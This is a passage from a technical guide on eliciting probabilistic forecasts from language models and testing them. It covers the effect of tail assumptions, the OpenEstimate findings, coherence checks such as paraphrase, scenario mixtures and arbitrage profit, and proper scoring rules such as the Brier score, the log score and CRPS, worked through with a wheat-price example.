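The model's five answers are identical in both rows. Switching from flat to exponential tails hardly changes the mean, but it raises the variance by 31% and the skew by more than half. The two outer ranges hold only a fifth of the probability but supply 61% of the variance with flat tails and 70% with exponential ones. The five answers also put no upper limit on the variance. If the chance of exceeding a price above 145 euros is inversely proportional to the square of that price, all five quantiles still hold and the variance is infinite.

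The choice of tail shape can decide the result of a test. If the model's actual errors had a variance of 620, the model would look overconfident to a tester who used flat tails and too cautious to one who used exponential tails. A sensible precaution is to calculate the result under both assumptions and draw a conclusion only if the two results agree. Asking for a p1 and a p99 also helps, although the model's answers there may be poor. The tester can avoid the problem by testing the quantiles themselves, for example by counting how often the outcome falls below the p10.

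Many analysts instead fit a named family of distributions. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (Pitcan, 2026) says the usual practice is to choose the parameters that minimise the squared gaps between the stated and fitted cumulative probabilities. This method gives smooth distributions but gives little weight to the tails. If the model gives an extreme price a 3% chance and the fitted curve gives it 1%, the squared gap is 0.0004. A gap of five percentage points near the median counts for about six times as much. The choice of family also restricts the shape of the distribution. For example, a normal distribution fitted to the wheat quantiles would have no skew.

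Evidence from people favours asking for a whole distribution and calculating the mean and standard deviation from it, even though asking for them directly would skip the conversion. Pitcan cites an experiment by Goldstein and Rothschild in which people built a whole distribution on a graphical interface. Statistics calculated from these distributions were more accurate than the same statistics when people stated them directly.

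### The open top bin

The probability format has the same problem whenever its last range has no upper limit. A well-known example is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected American forecasters' probabilities for inflation since 1968. Vansteenberghe (2026) explains in *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* that the survey's top range has been "4% or more" since 2014, which caps the measured variance as expected inflation approaches 4%.

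Suppose the ranges below 4% are half a point wide and an analyst treats the open range above 4% as ending at 4.5%. A forecaster whose distribution is normal with a mean of 3% and a variance of 1 puts 16% of the probability in the open range. The analyst, who uses the midpoint of each range, measures a variance of about 0.85. If the forecaster's mean rises to 5% while the variance stays at 1, about 84% of the probability falls in the open range, where the analyst can't see how it is spread, and the measured variance drops to about 0.12. The forecaster seems to have become much more certain as expected inflation rose, even though their uncertainty hasn't changed.

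Vansteenberghe repaired the data by fitting a normal distribution to each forecaster's probabilities at the boundaries between ranges, which lets the upper tail extend beyond 4%. This works only if enough of the probability lies in the closed ranges. In the last two quarters of 2022, more than four fifths of the probability was in the open range, so Vansteenberghe had to drop both quarters. The repair also assumes symmetry, so it can't be used to study skew.

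Someone testing a language model can avoid this problem by setting wide enough ranges or by asking the model for a few quantiles inside the open range. The problem is more likely to arise when a tester copies the survey's ranges to compare a model with the human panel. In a quarter like the end of 2022, both would appear to have tiny variances, and this agreement would not be evidence that their actual variances were similar.

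### What OpenEstimate found

*OpenEstimate* provides the most direct evidence on whether the choice among these formats matters. Its 178 questions ask about summary statistics from three datasets: 43 about jobs from the website Glassdoor, 61 about company finance from the database PitchBook, and 74 about health from NHANES, an American health survey. Some cover a whole dataset, but most concern a randomly chosen subgroup defined by up to three conditions, such as companies outside the US with more than ten employees. Each added condition had to shift the average by at least 5%. The models had no search tools. In the main experiment, they chose a distribution family (always normal, lognormal or beta) and gave its parameters.

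Because the questions use different units, the researchers compared each model with a simple statistical baseline that estimates the answer from five random records in the subgroup, such as five patients. The error ratio is the model's average absolute error divided by the baseline's. Most models' average errors were no lower than the baseline's, and some were significantly higher.

The estimate from OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than the five-record estimate on 74.3% of the health questions, 50.8% of the finance questions and 37.0% of the jobs questions. Against the 30-record estimate, it was closer on only 37.8% of the health questions and 8.7% of the jobs questions, but still 50.8% of the finance questions. Company funding is very uneven, so one huge company can distort even a sample of 30, which probably explains why more records didn't help the record-based estimate on finance.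 Starting from the model's distributions and adding five records beat using the five records alone about 70% of the time in all three domains.

The researchers scored the whole distribution with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is lower when a distribution concentrates its probability near the true value. They again divided the model's score by the baseline's, so a ratio above 1 means the model did worse than the five-record baseline.

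| Model | Finance | Health | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.01 | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| o3-mini | 0.99 | 1.35 | 3.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.04 | 1.65 | 2.50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.86 | 3.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.13 | 2.76 | 4.56 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.74 | 19.17 | 10.56 |

Only one ratio is below 1, and it is only slightly below. The last row shows how much damage unit errors can do. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so the levels are out of date, but the comparison between domains is still informative.

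The researchers also divided each stated distribution into four quarters of equal probability. If the distributions are calibrated, the true value should fall in each quarter 25% of the time. For every model and domain, it fell in the lowest quarter more than 25% of the time, so the models tended to overestimate. On the finance questions, it also fell in the highest quarter too often, as happens when distributions are too narrow. Even the best models needed three stated standard deviations to cover 80% of the true values in finance, whereas a normal distribution covers 80% within about 1.3. On the jobs questions, the stated spreads were about right or slightly too wide.

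The models do best on finance and worst on jobs by CRPS ratio, but their stated spread fits their actual error better on jobs than on finance. The finance ratios look good partly because five records are a poor guide to company funding. Relative accuracy alone would therefore not reveal that the models are most overconfident on finance. Within a domain, a wider distribution should also signal a larger likely error, which held for the health questions but not reliably for the other two domains.

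The researchers tested the effect of format by giving GPT-4o and o4-mini three versions of the prompt. One asked for the parameters of a distribution family, another for five quantiles, and the third for a mean and standard deviation. They compared errors, calibration, CRPS and stated standard deviations, and concluded that the prompt version had no consequential effect on performance. The system prompt, the temperature and the amount of reasoning also had no consequential effect.

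This is reassuring, but all three versions tell the model to reason before answering, watch the units and choose from the same three families. So the result suggests that a model which has already worked out a distribution can summarise it in several ways without much loss. It doesn't cover repeated sampling or token probabilities, and because the three families are smooth, the versions can't differ much in the tails.

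### When the format matters

The gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it is much larger. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a description of a known distribution and asked it to draw one outcome. For a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, the model assigned heads a probability of 67.8%.

For five of the six families of distributions, the model named the correct family and parameters 90% to 100% of the time, so misunderstanding the descriptions doesn't alone explain the errors in its samples. Arabi and colleagues measured those errors by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. After they subtracted the error that a perfect sampler would make by chance, the median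 distance for these five families ranged from 0.37 to 0.82.

Adjusting the temperature removed only 19% of the error, even when Arabi and colleagues used the right answer to choose the best possible temperature for each distribution. For distributions with few outcomes, they also calculated the model's probabilities exactly instead of drawing samples, and these were already wrong. Larger models without special training were no better. Training the small model to match target distributions removed 36% of the error on families of distributions it had not seen in training.

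The model also did poorly when asked to write out a probability for each outcome. Its lists had a median distance of 0.71 from the correct distribution, even though it could name the family and parameters. The same model could therefore pass a test when it names the distribution, but fail it both when it lists probabilities and when it is sampled repeatedly. Those failures would be weak evidence about its judgement of uncertainty, because the prompt already contained the right distribution.

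Hu and colleagues asked models to predict how a group of people would answer multiple-choice questions, and compared the models' stated percentages with their token probabilities. For every instruction-tuned model they tested (one trained further to follow requests, as chatbots are), stated percentages did much better, and token probabilities often did far worse than assigning every option the same probability. Base models, which lack that further training, did reasonably well with token probabilities. Predicting survey answers isn't the same as forecasting a price, but the result is a good reason to ask chatbots for their distributions in words.

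The answer format can even change the centre of the forecast. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared asking for one estimate with asking for five estimates and a weight for each. In one example, a model estimated the probability that a keen birdwatcher drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. It answered 2% when asked for one estimate. When asked for five, it gave values from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

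The formats agreed less well in a preregistered experiment by Jhang, which gave four models problems with exact answers. On problems that required updating a probability using new evidence, the average error was 5.05 percentage points for a single direct answer, 7.75 for five unweighted estimates and 10.51 for five weighted ones. Asking the model to work through the arithmetic first reduced the error to 0.76.

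Asking the models for weights raised the error by 2.75 points on the updating problems and by 2.05 points on problems about averaging two groups' rates. It also widened the gap between answers to positively and negatively worded versions of the same problem by 3.88 points. When Jhang averaged the same answers with equal weights instead, the results changed by less than 0.07 points. The request for weights had therefore led the models to produce worse estimates.

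Asking for more estimates didn't always increase the error, though. On the averaging problems, five unweighted estimates had an error of 0.08 points, against 7.89 for a direct answer. In an earlier experiment, which asked models how likely an event was after telling them it had happened, five weighted estimates increased one model's error by about 10 points and reduced another's by about 4. Asking for more detail may change the central forecast, so it is risky to take a point forecast from one prompt and a spread from another, because the two may not belong to the same distribution.

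These findings don't contradict *OpenEstimate*. Its three prompts all have the model reason first and then summarise the result, while the other studies changed the task itself, from describing a distribution to drawing from it, or from giving one answer to giving several. Jhang's results suggest that reasoning first matters a lot, at least for problems with an exact answer. The choice of model can matter more than any of this. Huang and colleagues found larger differences between the answers of different-sized Llama models than between one model's answers for different travellers or seasons.

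### Disagreement between answers

Researchers often ask a model the same question several times, or ask it to answer in the roles of many different people. The spread of the answers is an unreliable measure of the model's uncertainty, because it can be small when that uncertainty is high and large even when each answer is stated with high confidence.

In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) measured how much a model's answers differ when the same prompt is repeated and when the prompt changes. They asked GPT-5.4 to answer as the chief financial officer of a given company on a given date and to rate its optimism about the American economy from 0 to 100. They did this three times for each of 6,075 real survey responses from 2002 to 2025. The three answers to the same prompt had an average standard deviation of only 2.22 points. About 96% of the variance in the answers came from differences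 between the survey responses that the model was imitating.

The spread across the synthetic panel was much larger. The standard deviation of its ratings within a quarter averaged 12.3 points, compared with 16.5 for the real executives. The ratio of the synthetic standard deviation to the human one averaged 0.75, so the synthetic ratings varied about 25% less.

Most of that disagreement came from the prompt. If an executive had taken the survey before, Graham and colleagues included their earlier answers in the prompt. The ratio was 0.90 for these executives but only 0.26 for first-time respondents, for whom the model had little more than the company's profile and what it could find online. Without a history to imitate, the model gave nearly all of them similar ratings. A researcher could therefore widen or narrow the panel's spread by changing how much history the prompt includes.

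The ratio of 0.75 shows that the model understated the diversity of opinion among executives, but it is not evidence that the model is overconfident. The prompt called for a single number, so the model gave no variance or other measure of its uncertainty. The human figure doesn't measure uncertainty either. If every executive gave a rating of 60 while thinking that the economy could go either way, their ratings would show no disagreement even though they were all very uncertain.

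By the law of total variance, the variance of an equally weighted pool of stated distributions is the average stated variance plus the variance of the stated means. Suppose ten calls each return a wheat forecast with a standard deviation of 20 euros, and the means of those forecasts have a standard deviation of 2 euros. The pooled variance is then 400 plus 4. A tester who used only the disagreement between calls would report a standard deviation of 2 euros instead of 20. Lowering the temperature until all ten answers were identical would reduce that figure to zero, although each answer would still give a standard deviation of 20 euros.

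## Checking answers against each other before outcomes are known

A tester can check a model's distributions for coherence as soon as the model states them, by asking for the same distribution in two or more ways and comparing the answers. This requires no outcomes, so it also works for forecasts that nobody can grade for years, such as the price of wheat in 2035. The checks below range from rules that a model should hardly ever break to one that is much harder to satisfy.

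### Order and totals

A stated p90 can't be lower than the stated median. *Crossing-Free Probabilistic K-Line Forecasts Without Retraining* (2026) gives the example of a stock whose opening price has a p10 of 95, a median of 105 and a p90 of 100. No distribution has these quantiles, because the price can't have a 90% chance of being below 100 and only a 50% chance of being below 105. Such crossings can occur when a system produces each quantile independently. A language model that writes all its quantiles in one reply should rarely produce them, but a tester who asks for each quantile in a separate session may well find some. Sorting the values removes a crossing, but the tester should record it first.

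In the probability format, the chances of all the possible ranges must add up to 1, and a higher threshold can't be more likely to be exceeded than a lower one. For example, a candidate can't be more likely to win an election by at least 5% than by at least 1%. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They put related questions separately to a forecasting system that combines GPT-5.1 with web search. For an event and its opposite, the squared difference between the total probability and 1 averaged 0.047, a typical gap of about 22 percentage points. For sets of three or more exclusive outcomes, it averaged 0.224, or about 47 points. If a tester asked such a system about a price one range at a time, the probabilities could easily add up to 150%. The system was much better at keeping nested events in the right order, with an average violation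 of 0.019.

### Changing the units

If the model's p90 for the price of wheat is 126 euros per tonne, its p90 for the price per kilogram should be 12.6 cents, and its p90 for the logarithm of the price per tonne should be the logarithm of 126. Any change of scale that preserves the order of the values converts the quantiles in the same way as the values. A change that reverses the order also swaps the p10 and the p90. For instance, if the tester asks how many kilograms of wheat one euro will buy, the model's p10 should be about 7.9, because one euro buys that much at 126 euros per tonne.

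This check works for quantiles but not for means, which depend on the scale. A model can pass it by forecasting in euros and converting the result, so it is partly a test of arithmetic. The check is harder to pass when the new units suggest a different way of thinking about the question. If a price index is 120 today, a p90 of 126 for next year's index implies a p90 of 5% for inflation over the year, but a model might forecast the index by extending a trend and inflation by recalling past rates.

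Direct evidence on forecasts is lacking, but models make mistakes in ordinary arithmetic when the units change. Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, gave five open-weight systems 3,600 word problems and rewrote the quantities in other units and number formats. The systems solved 96.9% to 99.6% of the original problems, but the share they solved in every version ranged from 84.8% to 98.1%. The worst case was Mistral Small 4, whose accuracy fell from 98.0% to 69.9% when the units changed. It gave 265 answers that were wrong by an exact power of ten. If a forecaster made that mistake in a single upper quantile, the median would be unaffected but the variance would be badly wrong.

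Some of the apparent failures came from the grading program, which couldn't parse scientific notation written with a multiplication sign. Atta-Duncan had to correct for this before comparing the systems. Someone testing forecasts should read a sample of the raw answers before attributing failures to the model.

### Asking about the p90 directly

Suppose a model states a p90 of 145 euros for wheat. In a new session, the tester asks for the probability that the price will exceed 145 euros, and the answer should be 10%. If the model answers 25%, the same price is its p90 in one session and its p75 in the other. Repeating this for each stated quantile shows where the two versions of the distribution differ. For example, if the model gives a 25% chance of a price above its p90 and a 25% chance of one below its p10, the direct questions imply a much wider distribution, even though the two versions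 may have the same mean.

Mentioning 145 euros in a question may itself lead the model to give high prices more probability. Even irrelevant numbers can affect the answers. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes to their questions about stock returns, and one saying that the person's phone battery was at 70% made the model's answers significantly less coherent. A tester can check for such effects by also asking about thresholds between the stated quantiles. The wording must be exact too, because inflation "above 3%" and inflation "of at least 3%" are different events when the official figure is given in tenths of a point.

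Each question should go to a separate session, because models are far more coherent when their earlier answers are in the context. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tested three models on 30 sets of questions about real events. Ten sets tested whether probabilities add up to 1, ten tested whether they are ordered correctly across thresholds, and ten tested whether they stay consistent across paraphrases. In separate chats, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the sets that tested it. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed three of the 30 sets and Gemma 4 failed one.

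Andrews and Sarkar likewise found that asking OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 combinations of four return ranges in one request removed nearly all of its incoherence. These models can apply the rules of probability, but they don't reliably produce the same distribution in each new session. Asking questions in separate sessions tests for this inconsistency. It also matches how people use models, since two users rarely share a conversation.

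### Rewording the question

Paraphrasing a question should leave the whole forecast distribution unchanged. A yes/no forecast has only one probability to compare, but a change of wording can affect any part of a distribution. Suppose one wording gives a p10, median and p90 of 80, 100 and 145 euros, and another gives 86, 101 and 125. The median rises by only 1 euro, but the p10 rises by 6 and the p90 falls by 20, which makes the upper tail much shorter.

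The Wasserstein distance summarises such gaps in one number. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) uses it to compare a model's random draws with a target distribution. If $F$ and $G$ are the cumulative distributions, which give the probability of a value at or below each $x$, the distance is the area between them:

$$W_1=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}|F(x)-G(x)|\,dx.$$

The 1-Wasserstein distance between two forecasts equals the average absolute gap between their matching quantiles, so it has the same units as the forecasts. If one wording produced Ines's wheat forecast (a mean of 100 euros and a standard deviation of 5) and another Tom's (100 and 20), the distance would be about 12 euros although the means are identical. Shifting a whole distribution up by 12 euros gives the same distance, so a tester should also report the individual quantile gaps.

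Some of the distance will be noise, because a model may give different answers even to the same prompt. A distance can't be negative, so this noise always pushes it above zero. To test whether the wording also contributes, a tester can ask each version of the question ten times, average the ten answers at each quantile, and calculate the distance between the two averages. The tester then shuffles the 20 answers into two random groups of ten, recalculates the distance, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the original distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the wording probably made a difference.

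*A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) used this kind of shuffle to compare genuine answers with hallucinated ones. The average distance between the two groups was 1.02, but shuffled labels still gave 0.34, so comparing 1.02 with zero would have overstated the difference by about half.

More repetitions reduce the noise, but halving it takes four times as many answers. The tails need the most repetitions, since Huang and colleagues found most of the remaining variation there. Setting the temperature to zero would remove most of the noise, but then even a gap of a few cents would count as a real effect, so the size of the gap matters as well as its statistical significance.

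Noise doesn't explain all the effects of wording. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B the same questions five times, 95% of its answers were identical in all five rounds, so averaging them improved coherence only modestly. Adding irrelevant notes had much larger effects. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" made the model significantly less coherent, and the worst notes, including one that gave the person's gut feeling as a probability of around 70%, increased its incoherence about tenfold. Adding relevant information, such as a news headline about the company, could also reduce coherence.

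A prompt that improves point forecasts may not improve forecast distributions. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that prompt changes can improve a model's match with individual respondents while making its overall distribution of answers fit worse.

### Scenarios against the whole

In the most demanding check, the model forecasts the same quantity under different scenarios. Suppose it gives a normal harvest a probability of 0.7 and a drought a probability of 0.3. Its forecast for the wheat price has a mean of 100 euros and a standard deviation of 10 if the harvest is normal, and a mean of 160 and a standard deviation of 20 if there is a drought. Its unconditional forecast must then be a mixture of these two distributions, weighted by their probabilities.

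The mean of the mixture is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 160, or 118 euros. The law of total variance gives its variance:

$$(0.7\times 10^2+0.3\times 20^2)+(0.7\times 18^2+0.3\times 42^2)=190+756=946.$$

The 18 and 42 are the distances of the two means from 118. The standard deviation is about 30.8 euros, and four fifths of the variance comes from not knowing whether there will be a drought.

Now suppose that, in a separate session, the model gives its overall forecast as a normal distribution with a mean of 118 and a standard deviation of 15. The table compares this forecast with the mixture. The mixture's mean and standard deviation hold whatever the shape of the two scenario forecasts, but the other figures assume that both are normal.

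| | Implied by the scenarios | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 118 | 118 |
| Standard deviation | 30.8 | 15 |
| Skew | 1.0 | 0 |
| p10 | 89 | 99 |
| Median | 106 | 118 |
| p90 | 169 | 137 |
| Chance of a price above 150 | 21% | 1.6% |

The model's mean is exactly right, but nearly all its other answers are incoherent. Its stated variance of 225 is only slightly above the 190 that remains when the scenario is known, so it omits most of the drought risk.

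The scenarios must cover every possibility without overlapping, and they must change the forecast. A model that gives a mean of 118 and a standard deviation of 15 under both scenarios passes the check even though its forecasts ignore the drought.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, ran the equivalent check for yes/no events on seven recent models. In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt gives their track records. Separate calls ask for the probability of closure, the probability that one of the sources is careful, and the probability of closure if that source is careful or careless. The correct answers satisfy

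$$0.258\times 0.114+0.742\times 0.374=0.307,$$

where 0.258 is the probability that the source is careful and 0.307 is the overall probability of closure.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent models. Their overall answers differed from those implied by their own scenario answers by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had gaps at least twice as large when Potash measured them in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability). All seven models passed the simpler test of totals, with a median error of at most 0.02. They probably did so much better than Yuan's forecaster because the prompts contained all the evidence they needed. Models that reasoned longer were no more coherent.

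Potash also separated lasting incoherence from the effects of wording by asking some questions in three ways. Let $\bar r_i$ be the average gap for question $i$ over its three wordings, and let $\sigma^2$ be the typical variance of the gap between wordings. Even if a model has no lasting incoherence, an average of three noisy gaps has a variance of $\sigma^2/3$. Subtracting this gives

$$\text{persistent gap}^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bar r_i^{\,2}-\frac{\sigma^2}{3}.$$

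GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, 0.26 in log-odds, and similar noise. But GLM's persistent gap was 0.11, and could have been zero, while Gemini's was 0.28. Averaging over several wordings would therefore remove most of GLM's incoherence but not Gemini's. The same correction works for distributions if the tester defines the gap as the logarithm of the ratio of the stated standard deviation to the implied one. For the wheat forecast, this gap is the logarithm of 15/30.8, or about −0.72.

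The prompt has to state the scenario as a fact, because models tend to change their answers less when they are given information as hearsay. Potash told the models to suppose that they had learned the scenario from a completely reliable check. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models short descriptions and asked how likely a conclusion was before and after one new sentence, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 combinations of model and set-up, the probability moved further in the expected direction with the "learned" wording, by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points.

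A smaller movement can be reasonable, because hearsay is weaker evidence, and Jhang doesn't say how far the probabilities should have moved. But in several set-ups the hearsay wording also made the probabilities move in the wrong direction more often, which is harder to justify. If a tester wrote "analysts say there is a drought", the model's forecast could reasonably allow for the analysts being mistaken, and it would then be wrong to combine that forecast with the probability of an actual drought.

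The wording also affected the spread of the answers. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates of the probability instead of one, the spread of Gemma 31B's estimates narrowed by 13.3% after "learned" and widened by 7.6% after "someone said". Asking for five estimates also produced fewer answers of exactly 0% or 100% in every set-up. These spreads describe uncertainty about a probability, so they aren't forecast variances. They do suggest that a scenario's wording could change the variance a model states within that scenario.

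The parts can also be categories or subgroups instead of scenarios. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) compares the probability of a broad category with the probabilities of the narrower categories inside it. It also describes earlier work by Wolf and colleagues that compared a model's estimate for a whole population with a combination of its estimates for subgroups.

### Measuring incoherence as a guaranteed profit

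The gaps from different checks are in different units, so it is hard to tell which failure is worse. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues solved this problem for yes/no questions in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) by converting every failure into a trading profit. They used ten checks. Three compare an event with its opposite, with a paraphrase of itself, and with something it implies. Four combine two events using "and" and "or". The other three use conditional probabilities, and one of these is the scenario check with two scenarios.

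This measure of incoherence treats the model's probabilities as prices quoted by a market maker who adjusts them as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from $p_0$ to $p_1$ gains $\ln(p_1/p_0)$ if the event happens and $\ln[(1-p_1)/(1-p_0)]$ if it doesn't, and one of these is always a loss. The measure is the largest total profit that a trader can guarantee by trading on all the related questions. This profit is finite because the prices adjust, whereas a bookmaker with fixed prices could lose an unlimited amount.

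Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 under one wording and 0.4 under another. A trader moves both prices to 0.555. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.232 on the first wording and gains 0.327 on the second. If it doesn't happen, the trader gains 0.394 on the first and loses 0.299 on the second. The net profit is about 0.095 either way.

The logarithms make this measure sensitive to disagreements about rare events. Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.11 for the same event give a guaranteed profit of 0.057, while 0.45 and 0.55 give 0.010. Andrews and Sarkar instead measure the largest guaranteed profit from bets at fixed prices when the total stake is at most 1. The answers can be made coherent by changing each probability by at most this profit, and no smaller limit would be enough. In their example of a real model's answers about a stock, the profit is 0.0111, so moving each of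 the three contradictory probabilities by that amount makes them agree. This measure gives 0.05 for both of the pairs above, so it is less suited to finding faults in the tails.

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is at least 0.01, roughly what a trader could make if a model gave an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the checks on opposites, 56% of those on paraphrases and 47% of the scenario checks. o1-mini dates from 2024, but current models still had the same kinds of fault in the 2026 tests described above.

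Paleka and colleagues also compared incoherence with accuracy, measured by the Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better). Across forecasters built on eight models, more incoherent forecasters generally had worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.62 on market questions and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles. The correlation varied greatly between checks. It was 0.92 on market questions and 0.71 on news questions for the check that the probability of two events together equals the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. For the scenario check it was only 0.20 and −0.11, though a second measure of incoherence gave 0.77 and 0.06. They caution that they tested few forecasters and that better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate.

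Training for accuracy can also improve coherence, but not on every check. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied the ten checks to a small Qwen model before and after training it to forecast. The guaranteed profit a bettor could make from the model's answers to paraphrased questions fell from 0.030 to 0.020, but the model became less consistent about events and their opposites.

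All these experiments used yes/no probabilities, though Paleka and colleagues note that the method could extend to general distributions. A simple way to extend it is to turn a distribution into a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the price will exceed 90, 100 or 110 euros, and apply the checks at every threshold. Their definition of the profit can also be applied to two complete distributions. If two wordings of a question produce densities $f$ and $g$, the guaranteed profit becomes

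$$-2\ln\int\sqrt{f(x)\,g(x)}\,dx.$$

The trader's profit is about 0.75 for the forecasts of Ines and Tom, nearly eight times the profit from probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4. The trader earns it by moving both forecasts to a normal distribution with a mean of 100 euros and a standard deviation of about 6.9.

Andrews and Sarkar's published test comes closest to checking a whole distribution, because its four ranges cover every possible stock return and it tests all the combinations at once. It would still miss a disagreement within a range, such as one about how far the return might fall beyond one standard deviation.

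### Consistent but wrong

A model can pass all these checks and still be wrong. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the checks on paraphrases, opposites and scenarios. Giving the same answer repeatedly is even weaker evidence that a model is right. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) repeated each prompt ten times to see whether a model chose the same words for a risk, and checked separately whether it used "likely" for a less probable outcome than "unlikely". A model could choose the same word all ten times and still fail the second test.

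Experiments that force models to be coherent support the objection. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove opportunities for guaranteed betting profits. It became more coherent on the checks it had adjusted for, but not reliably on others, and its accuracy didn't reliably improve. Yuan and colleagues tried several methods on their GPT-5.1 system. Asking another language model to reconcile the answers removed every inconsistency but made the Brier score 4% worse. Mathematically adjusting the answers to the nearest coherent set also removed every inconsistency, and improved the score by 2.8%. The largest improvement, 9.3%, came from a small model trained to read the reasoning behind the conflicting forecasts before reconciling them, though it left 10% to 18% of the inconsistency in place. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%.

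Passing these checks is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is good, but failing them is strong evidence that something is wrong. If the scenarios imply a standard deviation of 30.8 euros and the model states 15, at least one figure is wrong by 7.9 euros or more, whatever the correct value is. The guaranteed profit has a similar meaning. Replacing 0.7 and 0.4 with 0.555 improves the combined logarithmic score of the two answers by 0.095 whether or not the event happens. But if the event happens, 0.7 was a better answer than 0.555. This may be one reason removing incoherence doesn't reliably improve accuracy on the original question.

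A failed check also doesn't show which answer to correct. Potash found that larger gaps went with larger errors in all seven models, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62, but which answer was worse depended on the model. When the two answers disagreed badly, the direct answer was usually further from the truth for Gemini, while the answer implied by the scenarios was usually further off for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek. Across all questions, the implied answer was closer to the truth only 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. In the wheat example, the model may have exaggerated the risk of drought when the tester mentioned it, so the tester shouldn't simply replace 15 with 30.8.

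Coherence checks can reveal large differences between models that look similar in accuracy. Across the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 to 0.199, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The profits clearly separated 101 of the 105 pairs of models, while the Brier scores separated only 32. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91, so on these questions the checks mostly magnified differences that were already faintly visible in accuracy. But both measures used the probabilities assigned to ranges of returns, so the comparison doesn't show how well accuracy on means alone would have predicted coherence.

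## Scoring distributions against outcomes

Coherence checks can show that two answers conflict, but judging how good either answer was requires an outcome. With that outcome, a tester can apply a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast distribution and an outcome into a single number. The tester can then compare models by their average scores over many questions.

Papers differ on whether a high score is good. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats scores as rewards, but most recent work treats them as penalties, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes. The scores below, except the ones Metaculus uses, are penalties, so lower is better.

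### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the distribution they actually believe. Write $S(F,y)$ for the penalty when the forecast is $F$ and the outcome is $y$. If the outcome $Y$ really comes from a distribution $G$, a proper rule satisfies

$$E_G[S(G,Y)]\le E_G[S(F,Y)]$$

for every forecast $F$. The rule is strictly proper if no other forecast does as well as $G$.

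Some natural scoring rules give forecasters a higher average score for misstating a probability. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened. A fair die has about a 17% chance of landing on six. Under this rule, someone who says 17% scores 0.72 on average, while someone who says 5% scores 0.80.

An improper score can rank a distorted forecast above the true distribution, even when the forecaster is a language model with no prize to win by shading its answers. If developers train a model on such a score, they will be training it to distort its forecasts.

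### Five scores for one price

Suppose the wheat price turns out to be 110 euros. Tom had forecast a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and Ines had forecast the same mean but a standard deviation of 5.

The Brier score is for yes/no events. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Tom gave a price above 105 euros a probability of 40%, so his score for that event is 0.6², or 0.36. If the true probability is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$, the expected score is

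$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=q(1-q)+(p-q)^2.$$

The forecaster cannot change $q(1-q)$, and the other term is zero only when $p=q$. The Brier score therefore elicits one probability, and the rest of the distribution does not affect the score.

The log score is $-\ln f(y)$, where $f$ is the stated probability density. Tom's density at 110 is 0.0176 per euro, which gives a score of 4.04. A forecaster who states $f$ when the true density is $g$ has an expected score that is too high by

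$$\int g(y)\ln\frac{g(y)}{f(y)}\,dy.$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It can't be negative, because $\ln x\le x-1$ for every positive $x$, and it is zero only if the two densities match. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected log score only by reporting the full distribution it believes.

So does the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2dz.$$

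Here $F(z)$ is the stated probability of an outcome at or below $z$, and the indicator is 1 if the outcome was at or below $z$ and 0 otherwise. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) point out in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that the CRPS is the Brier score for each threshold $z$, integrated over all thresholds. It is proper for the same reason as the Brier score, and forecasting $F$ when the true distribution is $G$ raises the expected score by $\int(F(z)-G(z))^2dz$. The CRPS has the same units as the outcome, and it equals the absolute error when a forecast puts all its probability on one value.

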